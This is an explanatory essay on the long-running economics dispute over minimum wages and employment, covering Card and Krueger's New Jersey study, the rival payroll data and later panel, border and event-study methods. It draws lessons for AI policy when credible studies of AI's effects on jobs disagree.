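# How AI policy can proceed when credible studies of AI harms disagree

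## What is the minimum wage dispute, and what does it have to do with AI?

A minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay that the law lets an employer offer. New Zealand passed the first modern minimum wage law in 1894, and many countries have followed. For most of that time, economists have argued about whether employers hire fewer low-paid workers when those workers cost more. The question matters because the policy is meant to help those workers, and it doesn't help the ones who lose their jobs because of it. It is among the most studied questions in economics, and economists still disagree about the answer. Officials who must now act on conflicting studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs face a problem that labour economists have faced for more than thirty years.

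In a poll from the late 1940s, 90% of economists agreed that raising the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers, according to Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*. In 2013, the University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets asked a panel of prominent academics whether raising the US federal minimum from $7.25 to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job. 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. Michael Greenstone of Chicago wrote that the evidence "pretty decisively shows no employment effect". Caroline Hoxby of Stanford thought high unemployment among the low-skilled showed that their wages were already too high.

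Economists still disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, even though American states set their own minimums and change them at different times, which gives researchers plenty of data to compare. In *What Can We Conclude from the Evidence on Minimum Wages and Employment?*, the economist David Neumark calls this close to an ideal laboratory, yet says the question is "still far from settled". He finds it even stranger that economists who have read the same studies summarise them in opposite ways. The argument has continued into 2026 over California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, reports both positive and negative estimates of the effect on employment, while Jeffrey Clemens and co-authors, whose work The Sling criticises, estimate that the industry lost 2.7% of its jobs.

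### Two models of the labour market

Theory cannot settle the minimum wage dispute because it supports two answers. In *The Economics of Minimum Wage Legislation*, an attack on the policy, Stigler (1946) included invented figures that show why.

| Workers hired | Value of what each extra worker produces | Wage that attracts this many workers | Cost of each extra worker to a lone employer |
|---|---|---|---|
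| 40 | $30 | $18 | $24 |
| 50 | $28 | $20 | $28 |
| 60 | $26 | $22 | $32 |
| 70 | $24 | $24 | $36 |

Stigler used these figures for a lone employer, but they work equally well for a competitive market, where many employers bid for the same people and none can set the wage. Employers keep hiring as long as another worker produces more than the going wage. Their bidding raises the wage to $24, at which 70 people want to work and the last of them produces exactly $24. If the law sets a minimum wage of $26, the last ten workers hired produce less than that, so employers let them go and 60 jobs remain.

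Neumark's *Employment effects of minimum wages*, published in IZA World of Labor, describes two ways that minimum wages lead to job losses. Employers replace some of the more expensive labour with machines or other inputs, and they raise prices, so they sell less and need fewer staff. Employers may also replace less skilled workers with more skilled ones, so total employment could barely change while the people the law is meant to help lose their jobs.

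The other model is monopsony, a labour market in which employers have enough power to pay workers less than they would have to under competition. The extreme case is a single employer. To attract more workers, it must offer a higher wage and pay that wage to its existing staff as well. If it goes from 40 workers at $18 to 50 at $20, its wage bill rises from $720 to $1,000. Each of the ten new workers therefore adds $28 to the wage bill, although each is paid only $20. Ten more would cost $32 each and produce output worth $26 each, so the employer stops at 50.

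With a minimum wage of $26, the employer can no longer keep wages down by hiring fewer people. It therefore gains by hiring until an extra worker produces just $26, which happens at 60 workers. That is ten more jobs than before, whereas the same minimum wage eliminated ten jobs in the competitive market. But a minimum wage above $28 would reduce employment below the original 50.

Stigler accepted this arithmetic but thought it had little to do with a national minimum wage, because the right floor would differ between occupations and firms and keep changing, and no government had the figures to find it. Low-wage industries also looked competitive to him. Monopsony became more widely accepted later, when economists dropped the idea that it needs a company town. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) describes how work from the 1980s onwards showed that employers can have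 some power over wages even when they compete, because finding another job takes effort and workers do not see all workplaces as interchangeable. Only data can show how much of this power low-wage employers have.

### What would have happened otherwise

Counting jobs before and after a minimum wage rise isn't enough to show its effect, because a recession or a tourist boom might arrive in the same month. Employment can also affect the minimum wage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) points out that high unemployment lets employers pay less, which may prompt calls for a higher minimum. Researchers need the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy or technology they are studying. They can't observe it, so they have to estimate it from what they can observe.

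The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Card and Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania is the famous example. Suppose a state's restaurants employ 1,000 people before a minimum wage rise and 980 a year after it. In the neighbouring state, which did not change its minimum wage, restaurant jobs fall from 1,000 to 970 over the same period. The method uses the neighbour's loss of 30 jobs as an estimate of what would have happened in the first state without the rise. The estimated effect is therefore −20 − (−30), a gain of 10 jobs.

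The comparison with the neighbour depends on what is usually called the parallel trends assumption, which Callaway (2022) describes in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*. The assumption is that, without the policy, the affected group would have followed the same path as the unaffected one. Researchers therefore use the comparison group's change to estimate how the affected group would have changed without the policy, which *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) calls an imputation. If the assumption fails, that estimate may be wrong. Callaway stresses that having repeated data does not guarantee that the assumption holds, and that researchers often struggle to judge in advance whether it will.

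Suppose a second team distrusts the neighbouring state as a comparison, perhaps because a factory closed there that year, and picks a more distant state where restaurant jobs held steady at 1,000. Its estimate is −20 − 0, a loss of 20 jobs. Both teams did the arithmetic correctly and used the same figures for the state that raised its wage. According to Neumark, the central conflict in the American research is likewise over whether to compare with states across the country or with places just over the border.

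### Jobs lost against pay gained

Even a firm estimate of jobs lost means little unless we know how much pay rose. The own-wage elasticity combines the two by dividing the percentage change in employment by the percentage change in the affected workers' average wage. If wages rise 10% and employment falls 2%, the elasticity is −2 ÷ 10, or −0.2.

Take 100 workers on $10 an hour, who earn $1,000 an hour between them. After the rise 98 of them earn $11, which makes $1,078. Two people are out of work, and the group as a whole has almost 8% more pay. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, give the general rule, which holds so long as hours per worker do not change much:

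change in total pay ≈ change in average wage × (1 + own-wage elasticity)

With an elasticity of −0.2, a 10% wage rise increases total pay by about 10% × 0.8, or 8%. At −1, each 1% wage rise eliminates 1% of the jobs, so total pay stays the same. Below −1, low-wage workers as a group earn less than before. This rule is exact only for small changes. With a 10% wage rise, total pay stays the same if about 9.1% of the jobs are lost, so the threshold is about −0.91.

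Dube and Zipperer call an effect small if the elasticity is less negative than −0.4, medium if it is between −0.4 and −0.8, and large if it is more negative than −0.8. They admit that others might choose different cutoffs.

Many studies report a different number, the change in jobs divided by the change in the *legal minimum*, which is easy to confuse with the own-wage elasticity. In an example from Dube and Zipperer, one study finds −0.10 for restaurants and another finds −0.02 for shops. The restaurants had far more minimum-wage staff, so the law raised average pay there five times as much, and both own-wage elasticities are −0.20. Neumark, on the other side of the debate, objects that people sometimes compare the legal-minimum figure with −1 and conclude that workers come out well ahead. Most of these studies include workers the law didn't affect, and many of the affected workers got only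 part of the legal increase, so Neumark thinks the corrected figure could be close to −1 or worse.

Believing in the competitive model does not tell anyone what the elasticity is, either. Dube and Lindner give the textbook formula for a market with two inputs, labour and capital:

elasticity = −(1 − s) × σ − s × η

Here s is labour's share in production, σ measures how easily employers can replace workers with capital, and η measures how sharply sales fall when prices rise. Suppose s is 0.3. If workers are hard to replace and sales fall little when prices rise (σ = 0.2, η = 0.5), the elasticity is −0.29. If workers are easier to replace and sales fall more sharply (σ = 0.8, η = 1.5), it is −1.01. A higher minimum wage reduces jobs in both markets, but it raises workers' total pay in the first and lowers it very slightly in the second.

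### What makes a study credible

From here on, a credible study is one whose data and method competent critics take seriously, whether or not its answer proves right. Critics first check whether there is good reason to think the comparison group shows what would have happened without the policy change, and whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. They also want proof that the policy had a direct effect. Dube and Zipperer, for instance, include a study in their collection only if it shows that the minimum wage raised the pay of the workers whose jobs the study counts. If pay didn't change, something else probably caused any change in jobs.

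Both sides of the minimum wage dispute call their preferred studies credible, so "credible" cannot simply mean "correct". In his review, Neumark finds that most of the studies he judges most credible point to job losses. *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies* (Allegretto, Dube and colleagues, 2016), a reply to Neumark and two co-authors, defends designs that put the effect on teenage employment near zero. Neumark argues that giving the best studies most of the weight is better than averaging all of them. That seems right, but he also concedes that researchers do not agree on which studies are best.

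### Facts, outcomes and values

People who quarrel over the minimum wage may disagree about any of three things, and more research helps with only some of them.

Economists who disagree about the minimum wage may disagree about the facts. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey that asked labour economists at 40 leading American universities how a 10% rise in the minimum wage would affect teenage employment. The median answer was a 1% fall, but a quarter of the economists expected a fall of 3% or more, and at least another quarter expected no fall. Better studies could in principle narrow that spread.

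Economists may disagree about which outcome matters. In 2015, 26% of the Chicago panel thought a $15 federal minimum wage would leave low-wage employment "substantially lower", according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*. When the panel considered $15 again during the pandemic, the question left out "substantially", and 50% agreed that employment would fall in many states, according to the Cato Institute. The pandemic explains part of the difference, but several panellists focused on the wording. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets what to answer if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%: "Is that a yes or a no?" He also asked over what period. Two economists with identical forecasts could give different answers if one was thinking of jobs and the other of total pay.

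Economists may also disagree about values. Total pay can rise while the least skilled workers lose their jobs, and an estimate of job losses cannot settle whether that is a fair exchange. On the 2013 panel, 34% expected the $9 minimum to make jobs noticeably harder to find, yet only 11% opposed the increase, so at least two thirds of those who expected this harm did not oppose the increase. In a survey by Fuchs and colleagues, respondents' views on redistribution, equality and social responsibility accounted for about half of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage. Their estimates of teenage job losses accounted for 2.5%, and for practically nothing once their values were taken into account. The survey was small (65 replies, a 39% response rate), and Fuchs and colleagues mention another, by Robert Whaples, in which economists who expected larger losses supported the policy less.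 Still, it would be rash to expect a perfect study of employment to end the argument over policy.

### The same problem in AI policy

A government that wants to know whether AI is taking jobs from young workers cannot observe the same economy without AI. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it by making comparisons, for instance between occupations whose work AI can do and occupations whose work it mostly cannot. Credible studies of AI and employment already disagree. Even if they agreed on the number of jobs, officials would still have to decide whether jobs, pay or hours should count, and how to weigh a graduate who cannot find a first job against customers who get a cheaper service. The minimum wage dispute therefore raises practical questions for AI policy. Why do able researchers get different answers from the same data, and does more data reduce the disagreement?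 How closely does the evidence on AI resemble the evidence on minimum wages? Have any institutions settled a dispute like this, or set policy in spite of it? And what should a government do while researchers still disagree, given that waiting has drawbacks too?

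## What happened when two teams studied New Jersey's 1992 increase?

Before the 1990s, most American evidence on minimum wages came from time-series studies of teenagers. These used many years of national employment figures to check whether fewer teenagers had jobs when the minimum was high relative to other pay, after allowing for recessions. Charles Brown and colleagues reviewed this work in 1982 and found that a 10% rise in the minimum typically cut teenage employment by 1% to 3%, though they thought the lower half of that range more likely. According to the Cato Institute, every estimate they reviewed was negative, but only about half were statistically significant, meaning too far from zero to put down to chance.

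These studies had no unaffected group, because a federal minimum covers the whole country. Other research, including Richard Lester's in the 1960s, compared businesses affected by a minimum wage with unaffected ones, and often found no job losses. In *Minimum Wages and Employment*, David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) took the same approach when New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not.

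### The telephone survey

In early 1990 New Jersey's legislature voted to raise the state minimum wage to $5.05 an hour on April 1, 1992. That was 18.8% more than the $4.25 minimum in force just before that date, and it gave New Jersey the highest state minimum in the country. A recession began in the meantime, and in March 1992 legislators voted to spread the increase over two years. They didn't have enough votes to override a veto, and the governor let the full increase take effect before vetoing the change. The recession made the case more useful to researchers because a boom could not have hidden any job losses.

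Card and Krueger had an interviewer telephone Burger King, KFC, Wendy's and Roy Rogers restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase. Managers at 410 restaurants answered, 331 of them in New Jersey and 79 in Pennsylvania. About eight months later, the researchers called the same restaurants again. An interviewer drove to the 39 that did not respond by telephone to see whether they were still open. Six had closed permanently, and the researchers included them in the comparison as having no workers.

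The law clearly raised pay. The average starting wage rose from $4.61 to $5.08 in New Jersey and hardly moved in Pennsylvania. The survey measured employment in full-time equivalents, with each part-time worker counting as half a full-time one:

| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

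Difference-in-differences subtracts Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's, which gives 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75, or 2.76 before rounding. That is a relative gain of about 13%. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate might move by chance with a different sample of restaurants, was 1.36. Two standard errors either way gives a range from almost no gain to more than five extra workers per restaurant. Card and Krueger wrote that they had found "no indication" that this increase had destroyed jobs, but they didn't conclude that minimum wages create them.

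More than three quarters of the relative gain came from the fall in Pennsylvania, where the sample was only 79 restaurants. If something unusual had happened to them, the result would be wrong. Card and Krueger therefore ran a check that used no Pennsylvania data. Some New Jersey restaurants already paid $5.00 or more, so the law barely affected them. They lost 2.04 workers on average, close to Pennsylvania's loss, while restaurants that had paid $4.25 gained 1.32. The similar losses are good evidence that Pennsylvania was a reasonable comparison.

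Other checks gave weaker support for a large gain. When the researchers compared restaurants only within the same part of each state, they could no longer rule out an effect of zero. When they used the percentage change at each restaurant, the gain shrank to about 5%, with a standard error just as large. About 30% of the variation in reported employment also appeared to be error, based on 11 restaurants that the interviewer had accidentally surveyed twice in the first round.

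### The payroll records

In March 1995 Richard Berman, a lobbyist for restaurant companies, attacked the survey in the *Wall Street Journal*. Berman ran the Employment Policies Institute, which had collected payroll records from 71 fast-food restaurants in the two states. Employment varied much less in these records than in the survey, and Berman called the survey data "worse than flawed". The American Prospect (2001), a magazine critical of Berman, describes the campaign that followed, which targeted the two economists with opinion articles and private whispering.

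Berman's institute had an interest in the answer. Schmitt (1996), writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a rival think tank, says in *The Minimum Wage and Job Loss* that manufacturers, restaurants and retailers funded Berman's institute. NELP (2015), a workers' rights group, cites a *New York Times* report and calls the institute a front organisation for low-wage employers who oppose minimum wage increases. Neither source is neutral, but nobody in the dispute seems to have denied that the institute had a stake, and the two economists who used its data acknowledged it.

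Those economists were Neumark, then at Michigan State University, and William Wascher of the Federal Reserve Board. Their first draft, in March 1995, used only the institute's 71 restaurants. Employment grew in both states but more slowly in New Jersey, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. They then gathered records from another 150 restaurants, and the institute supplied nine more. Using all 230, they estimated in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* that the increase had reduced employment by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania, a statistically significant loss. Card and Krueger's survey showed a gain of 17.6% for comparable restaurants.

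Payroll records show the hours that a restaurant paid for, whereas a manager on the telephone may guess, or may count part-time staff differently in February and November. Neumark and Wascher also took the suspicion about the institute seriously. By their account, which Schmitt quotes, they spoke to every franchise owner who had supplied data, obtained signed statements with the payroll figures, and contacted every franchisee in an industry directory to make sure that the institute had not held back records that didn't suit it.

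The third draft, in November 1995, reported the two sources separately. The institute's restaurants showed a relative loss of 0.95 full-time-equivalent workers each, with a standard error of 0.48. The restaurants the economists had recruited showed a loss of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.46. Neither estimate was statistically significant on its own, but a rough weighted average of the two is −0.7, with a standard error of about 0.33, which is significant. The headline finding therefore depended on combining them.

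Neumark and Wascher defended combining the two samples by arguing that chance could explain the difference between their estimates. That is true, since the estimates are only 0.45 apart and each is uncertain by about that much. Schmitt replied that employment changes were far more spread out in one sample than in the other, which would happen less than one time in a hundred if both samples came from the same population of restaurants. That is a good reason to doubt how the institute found its restaurants, which neither it nor the two economists had explained. But Schmitt went too far in claiming that the economists' own 150 restaurants supported Card and Krueger. The estimate from those restaurants was still a loss, and although it was too imprecise to rule out zero, that doesn't show that the effect was zero.

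The payroll figures also measured something different, hours worked, so a 4.6% fall could mean shorter shifts with nobody dismissed. Starting pay rose about 10%, so if the fall did mean lost jobs, the own-wage elasticity was roughly −0.46 and total pay still rose about 5%. The true elasticity is probably more negative, because staff who already earned more than the minimum probably got smaller raises.

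### The official records

Card and Krueger looked for payroll data that neither side had collected. American employers report their number of workers to state agencies every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps the records. They applied for access and pulled out every restaurant they could find from a set of large fast-food chains. This gave them 437 reporting units in New Jersey and 127 in the seven Pennsylvania counties of the original survey, with some units combining several restaurants. They circulated the first results in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (Card and Krueger, 1998), and the *American Economic Review* published the final version in December 2000.

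From February to November 1992, the months closest to the survey's, average employment rose by 0.57 workers in New Jersey and fell by 0.54 in the seven Pennsylvania counties. The relative gain was 1.1 workers, compared with 2.4 in the survey when the researchers recounted it by number of workers to match the official records. Averaging February with March and November with December reduced the gain to about 0.5. In *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (2000) described most such differences as small and statistically insignificant, and concluded that the increase had "little or no systematic effect" on fast-food employment. They presented the official records as confirming their key findings. The records do support the finding that New Jersey lost no jobs relative to Pennsylvania, but they offer much less support for the 13% gain.

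Card and Krueger also responded to Neumark and Wascher's argument that employment in the survey fluctuated too much to be believable. Employment fluctuated about as much in the official records. Card and Krueger added that random errors in reported employment make an estimate less precise but do not push it up or down, as long as managers in both states make the same kinds of errors.

Card and Krueger then examined the rival data, which Neumark and Wascher had shared with them. Within New Jersey, the payroll sample and the survey both showed employment growing faster in areas where the law had raised wages more. The two sources differed on Pennsylvania, where the payroll sample showed employment rising. Card and Krueger traced this to one Burger King franchisee, who had provided all the Pennsylvania data in the institute's original sample. They also found that restaurants reporting fortnightly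 payrolls showed faster growth than those reporting weekly or monthly, perhaps because Thanksgiving and a December storm fell differently in each kind of pay period. More of the Pennsylvania restaurants reported fortnightly, and when Card and Krueger adjusted for this, hours grew at virtually the same rate in the two states.

The 1996 federal increase reversed the comparison by raising the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, which already required more. If minimum wages eliminate many fast-food jobs, fast-food employment in Pennsylvania should then have fallen relative to New Jersey's. Card and Krueger again found little systematic effect.

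The same issue of the journal carried a comment, *Minimum Wages and Employment*, in which Wascher and Neumark (2000) held to their conclusion that fast-food employment in New Jersey had declined relative to Pennsylvania. They still argued that the survey was too noisy, and showed that other ways of calculating percentage changes made its figures look more erratic compared with theirs. Later they put less weight on New Jersey and more on the rest of the literature. In *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Neumark and Wascher (2007) reviewed studies from the United States and other countries and found a wide range of estimates. The Cato Institute quotes their conclusion that it was "clearly incorrect" to say that recent research failed to support the traditional view.

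### What the exchange settled

| Data | Who selected the restaurants | Measure | New Jersey's change relative to Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | Card and Krueger | Full-time equivalents | +2.76 per restaurant (about +13%) |
| Payrolls, 71 restaurants | Employment Policies Institute | Paid hours, as full-time equivalents | −0.95 per restaurant |
| Payrolls, 150 restaurants | Neumark and Wascher | Paid hours, as full-time equivalents | −0.50 per restaurant |
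| Payrolls, all 230 restaurants | Both of the above | Paid hours | −4.6% |
| Official records, seven Pennsylvania counties | Card and Krueger, from all restaurants in chosen chains | Number of workers | +0.5 to +1.1 per reporting unit (about +1% to +3%) |

The two teams mostly disagreed about Pennsylvania, which both used to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase. Employment in New Jersey rose slightly in the survey, the official records and the institute's original payrolls. In Pennsylvania, it fell by about two workers per restaurant in the survey, fell by half a worker or less in the official records, and rose in the payrolls. Each team's Pennsylvania estimate was based on a small number of restaurants.

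The official records made a large gain or a large loss of jobs look unlikely, but they could not rule out a small loss. In the seven-county comparison, the spread of employment changes implies a standard error of roughly 1.1 workers, so the plausible range runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 7%. Using a wider group of 14 Pennsylvania counties limits the plausible loss to about 2%. If fast-food employment responds as teenage employment does, the time-series studies would have predicted a loss of between 1.9% and 5.6% for an increase of this size. Neumark and Wascher's estimate of a 4.6% loss falls within that range. So the economists were arguing over whether the effect was close to zero or a loss of a few per cent, and no data set on New Jersey was precise enough to settle that.

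The official records also didn't show whether hours fell, because employers didn't report them. A restaurant that kept its staff but shortened shifts would report the same number of workers. Card and Krueger's adjustment of the rival team's payroll data suggests that hours did not fall, but it relies on an explanation involving holidays and weather that they offered only as a suspicion.

The biggest limitation was that there was only one increase, in one state, with one neighbour for comparison. Surveying more restaurants would not have removed it. The standard errors treat each restaurant as separate evidence, but a change in Pennsylvania's economy could have affected all its restaurants together. Neighbouring states can differ a good deal. In *Reply to "Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies"* (2017), Neumark and Wascher note that in 2015 teenage unemployment was more than four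 times the overall rate in New York and only twice the overall rate in Pennsylvania. The 1996 test helps, because a coincidence is less likely to happen twice in opposite directions, but it involves the same two states and industry. Someone who accepted every number in Card and Krueger's reply could reasonably doubt that the results were a good guide to the effects of a bigger increase, or to what would happen in shops in Mississippi. To answer that, researchers would need to study many more increases and agree on how to compare them.

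### Who held the data

Berman was right that payroll records are usually more accurate than a manager's memory, but accurate records from unusual restaurants can give a worse answer than rough figures from typical ones. Card and Krueger got answers from 87% of the restaurants they tried to survey. The institute's first sample was about 15% the size of their list, and outsiders did not know how the institute had chosen the restaurants in it. Neumark and Wascher could confirm that each payroll was genuine and check that the institute had not hidden any, but neither step could make one franchisee's restaurants representative of eastern Pennsylvania.

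Access to the data also mattered. Card and Krueger put their survey data online but withheld the restaurants' addresses because they had promised confidentiality, so the institute could not match its sample to theirs exactly. Berman promised in June 1995 to make the institute's payroll data available to other researchers. According to Schmitt, the institute had not done so by January 1996, and only Neumark and Wascher had seen the data. Critics could point out who had paid for the data but could not show what was wrong with them until Card and Krueger examined the records themselves and found the problems with the Pennsylvania restaurants and the pay periods.

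The government's records were also confidential, but researchers at any eligible organisation could apply to use them. Employers had filed them for tax purposes before anyone was arguing about the survey. The records already existed when Berman's article appeared in March 1995, but Card and Krueger didn't publish their first results from them until three years later. A government facing a similar dispute over AI and jobs could save some of that time by opening the employment records it already holds to researchers on both sides.

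## Why do rival methods reach different answers from the same data?

Card and Krueger studied one minimum-wage increase. Between 1979 and 2016, American states made 138 increases of more than 25 cents an hour that affected more than 2% of workers. Both sides of the dispute have studied these increases, often with the same public records. A storm or a factory closure in one state has little effect on an average over 138 increases. But researchers still have to decide which places to compare, over which years, and how much weight to give each increase, and the rival teams decide differently.

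### Every state against every other

In the early 1990s Neumark and Wascher began working with a panel, which is data on the same states over many years. They and many later researchers estimated an equation of this kind:

log employment = β × log minimum wage + state effect + year effect + error

The logarithms let economists read β as the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. The state effect is a constant that absorbs lasting differences between states, such as one always having fewer people in work than another. The year effect absorbs anything that hits every state at once, such as a national recession. The estimate of β then depends on whether a state's employment is unusually low in the years when its minimum wage is unusually high. Economists call this method two-way fixed effects. In lecture slides published by the Hoover Institution (2022), Neumark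 reports that many such estimates of β lie between −0.1 and −0.2, with larger losses among the least skilled.

The usual objection is that states that raise their minimum wages were already on a different path. Allegretto and colleagues argue that most of the teenage job losses in these panels reflect trends that began before the increases. Dube and Lindner show something similar for restaurants. They compare the 35 states that set their own higher minimum at some point after 1980 with the 15 that never did. Between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, restaurant employment in the 35 fell a long way relative to the 15. The two groups had almost the same minimum wage in 1980 and in 1995, so something else must have caused most of that fall. But the equation compares each state with its own average over the whole period, so high employment in the 1980s makes employment look low in the 2010s,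 when those states had high minimum wages.

Dube and Lindner then compare the two groups before and after 2014, when many of the 35 states raised their minimum wages. With 2010 to 2013 as the "before" period, the own-wage elasticity for restaurants is 0.13, a slight gain in jobs. When they extend that period back to 1980, the elasticity becomes −0.76. The years after 2014 are the same in both calculations, so the change comes from adding the data from 1980 to 2009. The change is large, though both estimates are imprecise (the standard errors are 0.27 and 0.36).

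Timing causes another problem. Suppose one state raised its minimum wage in 2004 and is still slowly losing jobs because of it when a second state raises its own in 2008. If the second state loses 2% of its jobs because of the new law while the first loses another 2%, a comparison of the two shows no effect. Two-way fixed effects include many comparisons like this, and in bad cases they give some states' results a negative weight in the average. Correcting the problem can make the estimated loss larger. In a tutorial by Carlos Mendez (2026) of Nagoya University, which uses county data on teenage employment from 2001 to 2007, the fixed-effects estimate is −0.038 and the modern one is −0.057, a 50% larger loss.

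### Neighbours across a state line

Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich extended the New Jersey approach to the whole country in 2010. They gave every pair of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border its own year effects, so that the equation compared each county only with its neighbour. Restaurant pay rose strongly on the side that raised its minimum wage, and they found no fall in restaurant jobs. A model with ordinary fixed effects had suggested job losses in the same data.

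Neighbouring counties probably share a regional slump or a good tourist season, and Allegretto and colleagues found that their employment levels and changes are more alike than those of counties picked at random. But people can cross the border. If ten restaurant jobs move from one county to the other, the comparison shows a gap of 20, though the two counties together have lost none. Border counties in the western United States also tend to have few people, so they may be a poor guide to Los Angeles. Neumark and Wascher doubt that the chosen neighbours are valid comparisons, and argue that using nearby areas doesn't change the findings much.

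Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2023), in *What's Across the Border?*, accepted local comparisons but objected to the county pairs, because neighbouring counties can belong to different local economies. They instead used commuting zones, which are groups of counties that form one local labour market, and kept only those that cross state lines. Their estimates again showed job losses. Their preferred own-wage elasticity was about −1.5, which means employment fell enough to reduce restaurant workers' total pay.

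Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, replied that the losses came from the 1990s, when minimum wages on the two sides of these borders hardly differed. They illustrated this with the gaps between the two sides, in logs:

| Starting year | Minimum wage gap, start → 2019 | Restaurant employment gap, start → 2019 | Change in employment ÷ change in minimum wage |
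|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.04 → 0.18 | −0.04 → −0.05 | −0.07 |
| 1990 | 0.01 → 0.18 | 0.07 → −0.05 | −0.71 |

The later starting year gives almost no effect and the earlier one gives a large loss, mostly because employment had fallen before the minimum wages moved apart. When Dube and colleagues restricted the data to the years since 2000, they found little effect whether they used commuting zones, county pairs or all states. They also conceded that the 2010 study used a version of the fixed-effects equation they now consider outdated. In a later version of their paper, Jha and colleagues (2026) still prefer commuting zones and attribute the conflict to an upward bias in the county-pair estimates.

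Dube and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least on the 1990s, because a minimum wage that barely differed across the border can't have caused much of the difference in jobs. But their own replacement estimates are less decisive than they seem. Using 45 separate events, they get own-wage elasticities from −0.39 to 0.49 depending on the version, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero.

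### One increase at a time

The replacement was an event study, which tracks jobs in each period before and after a dated increase. Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Ben Zipperer published the best-known version in 2019. For each of the 138 increases, they built a separate data set with the state that raised its minimum and the states that made no change for several years before or after. Each data set ran from three years before the increase to five years after it. They stacked the data sets and estimated one average effect. A trend from the 1980s can't affect the result for a 2006 increase, because that data set doesn't go back that far. The method also avoids using states still adjusting to their own recent increases as comparisons.

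They also counted jobs in a new way. When a state raises its minimum wage to $12, jobs paying less than $12 disappear from the records, either because employers raise the pay or because they cut the job. The number of jobs paying $12 or a little more should rise. If it rises by as much as the number below $12 falls, the law has moved people to higher pay without reducing employment. In the stacked version, the number of jobs paying up to $4 below the new minimum fell by about 1.7% of total employment, and the number paying from the new minimum to $5 above it rose by about 1.7%.

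Dube and Lindner later used a similar design for restaurants, with 60 events. They merged minimum-wage increases that a state had phased in over several years, and stopped following each event before the next federal increase. The own-wage elasticity was −0.03 (standard error 0.15), whereas a fixed-effects model using data from 1980 to 2019 gave −0.52. They concluded that event studies should be the default.

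### The same design with other choices

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accepted that advice for the sake of argument in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (June 2026). They kept the 2019 team's stacked design, data, increases and years, but changed four choices: whether to divide jobs by a changing population, which wages to include, whether to give large states more weight, and how to treat increases that come close together. Because the paper doesn't defend fixed effects, it is a good test of how much these smaller decisions matter.

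The table gives their estimates of how an average increase (about 10%) changed total employment over the following five years. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Measure of employment | Large states count for more | Every state counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs ÷ population at the time | −0.13% (0.39) | +0.11% (0.31) |
| Jobs ÷ a fixed population | −0.61% (0.28) | −1.32% (0.38) |
| Number of jobs, in logs | −0.52% (0.27) | −1.38% (0.35) |

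Neither figure in the top row is statistically significant, and every other figure is a loss that is significant or nearly so. But the gap between −0.13% and −0.61% is less meaningful than it looks, because the first estimate has a plausible range of about −0.9% to +0.6%, which includes the second.

These are also estimates for the whole economy, where Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find no detectable rise in average earnings. That isn't surprising, since most workers earn far more than the minimum wage, but it means the results fail Dube and Zipperer's check for a rise in pay.

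The restaurant results pass that check and are the strongest evidence in the paper. For a 10% increase in the minimum wage, average restaurant pay rose by about 1.4%, and all 18 of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's main estimates for restaurants show significant falls in employment, of between 0.9% and 2.0%. Even the versions that divide by a changing population show losses. The own-wage elasticities run from −0.57 to −1.44, so restaurant workers as a group gain total pay at the mild end of the range and lose it at the other.

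### Dividing by population

A bigger state has more jobs, so researchers often divide jobs by population to put states on the same scale. The trouble starts if the population changes too:

- Before the increase: 600 jobs ÷ 1,000 people = 60%
- After the increase: 594 jobs ÷ 990 people = 60%

Six jobs have gone, but the ratio of jobs to people hasn't changed. If people left because the higher minimum wage cost them their jobs, the ratio hides the losses the researcher is looking for. If they left because of high rents, dividing by population is right. A state with 1% fewer people should have about 1% fewer jobs, and without the division the researcher would wrongly attribute that loss to the minimum wage. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), a commentary from the free-market Manhattan Institute, makes this distinction and asks whether the states that raise minimum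 wages also have problems, such as housing costs, that drive people away.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find that population fell by about 0.8% after a minimum wage increase when every state counts equally. When large states count for more, the fall is 0.2% and could easily be chance. Minimum wages probably did not cause all of the 0.8% fall. In the same equally weighted results, an average increase removed about 1.5% of all jobs from the pay range just below the new minimum, a number equal to roughly 1% of the population. If minimum wages had caused the whole fall, about four people would have left for every five jobs the law directly affected, even though most of those jobs reappeared at higher pay.

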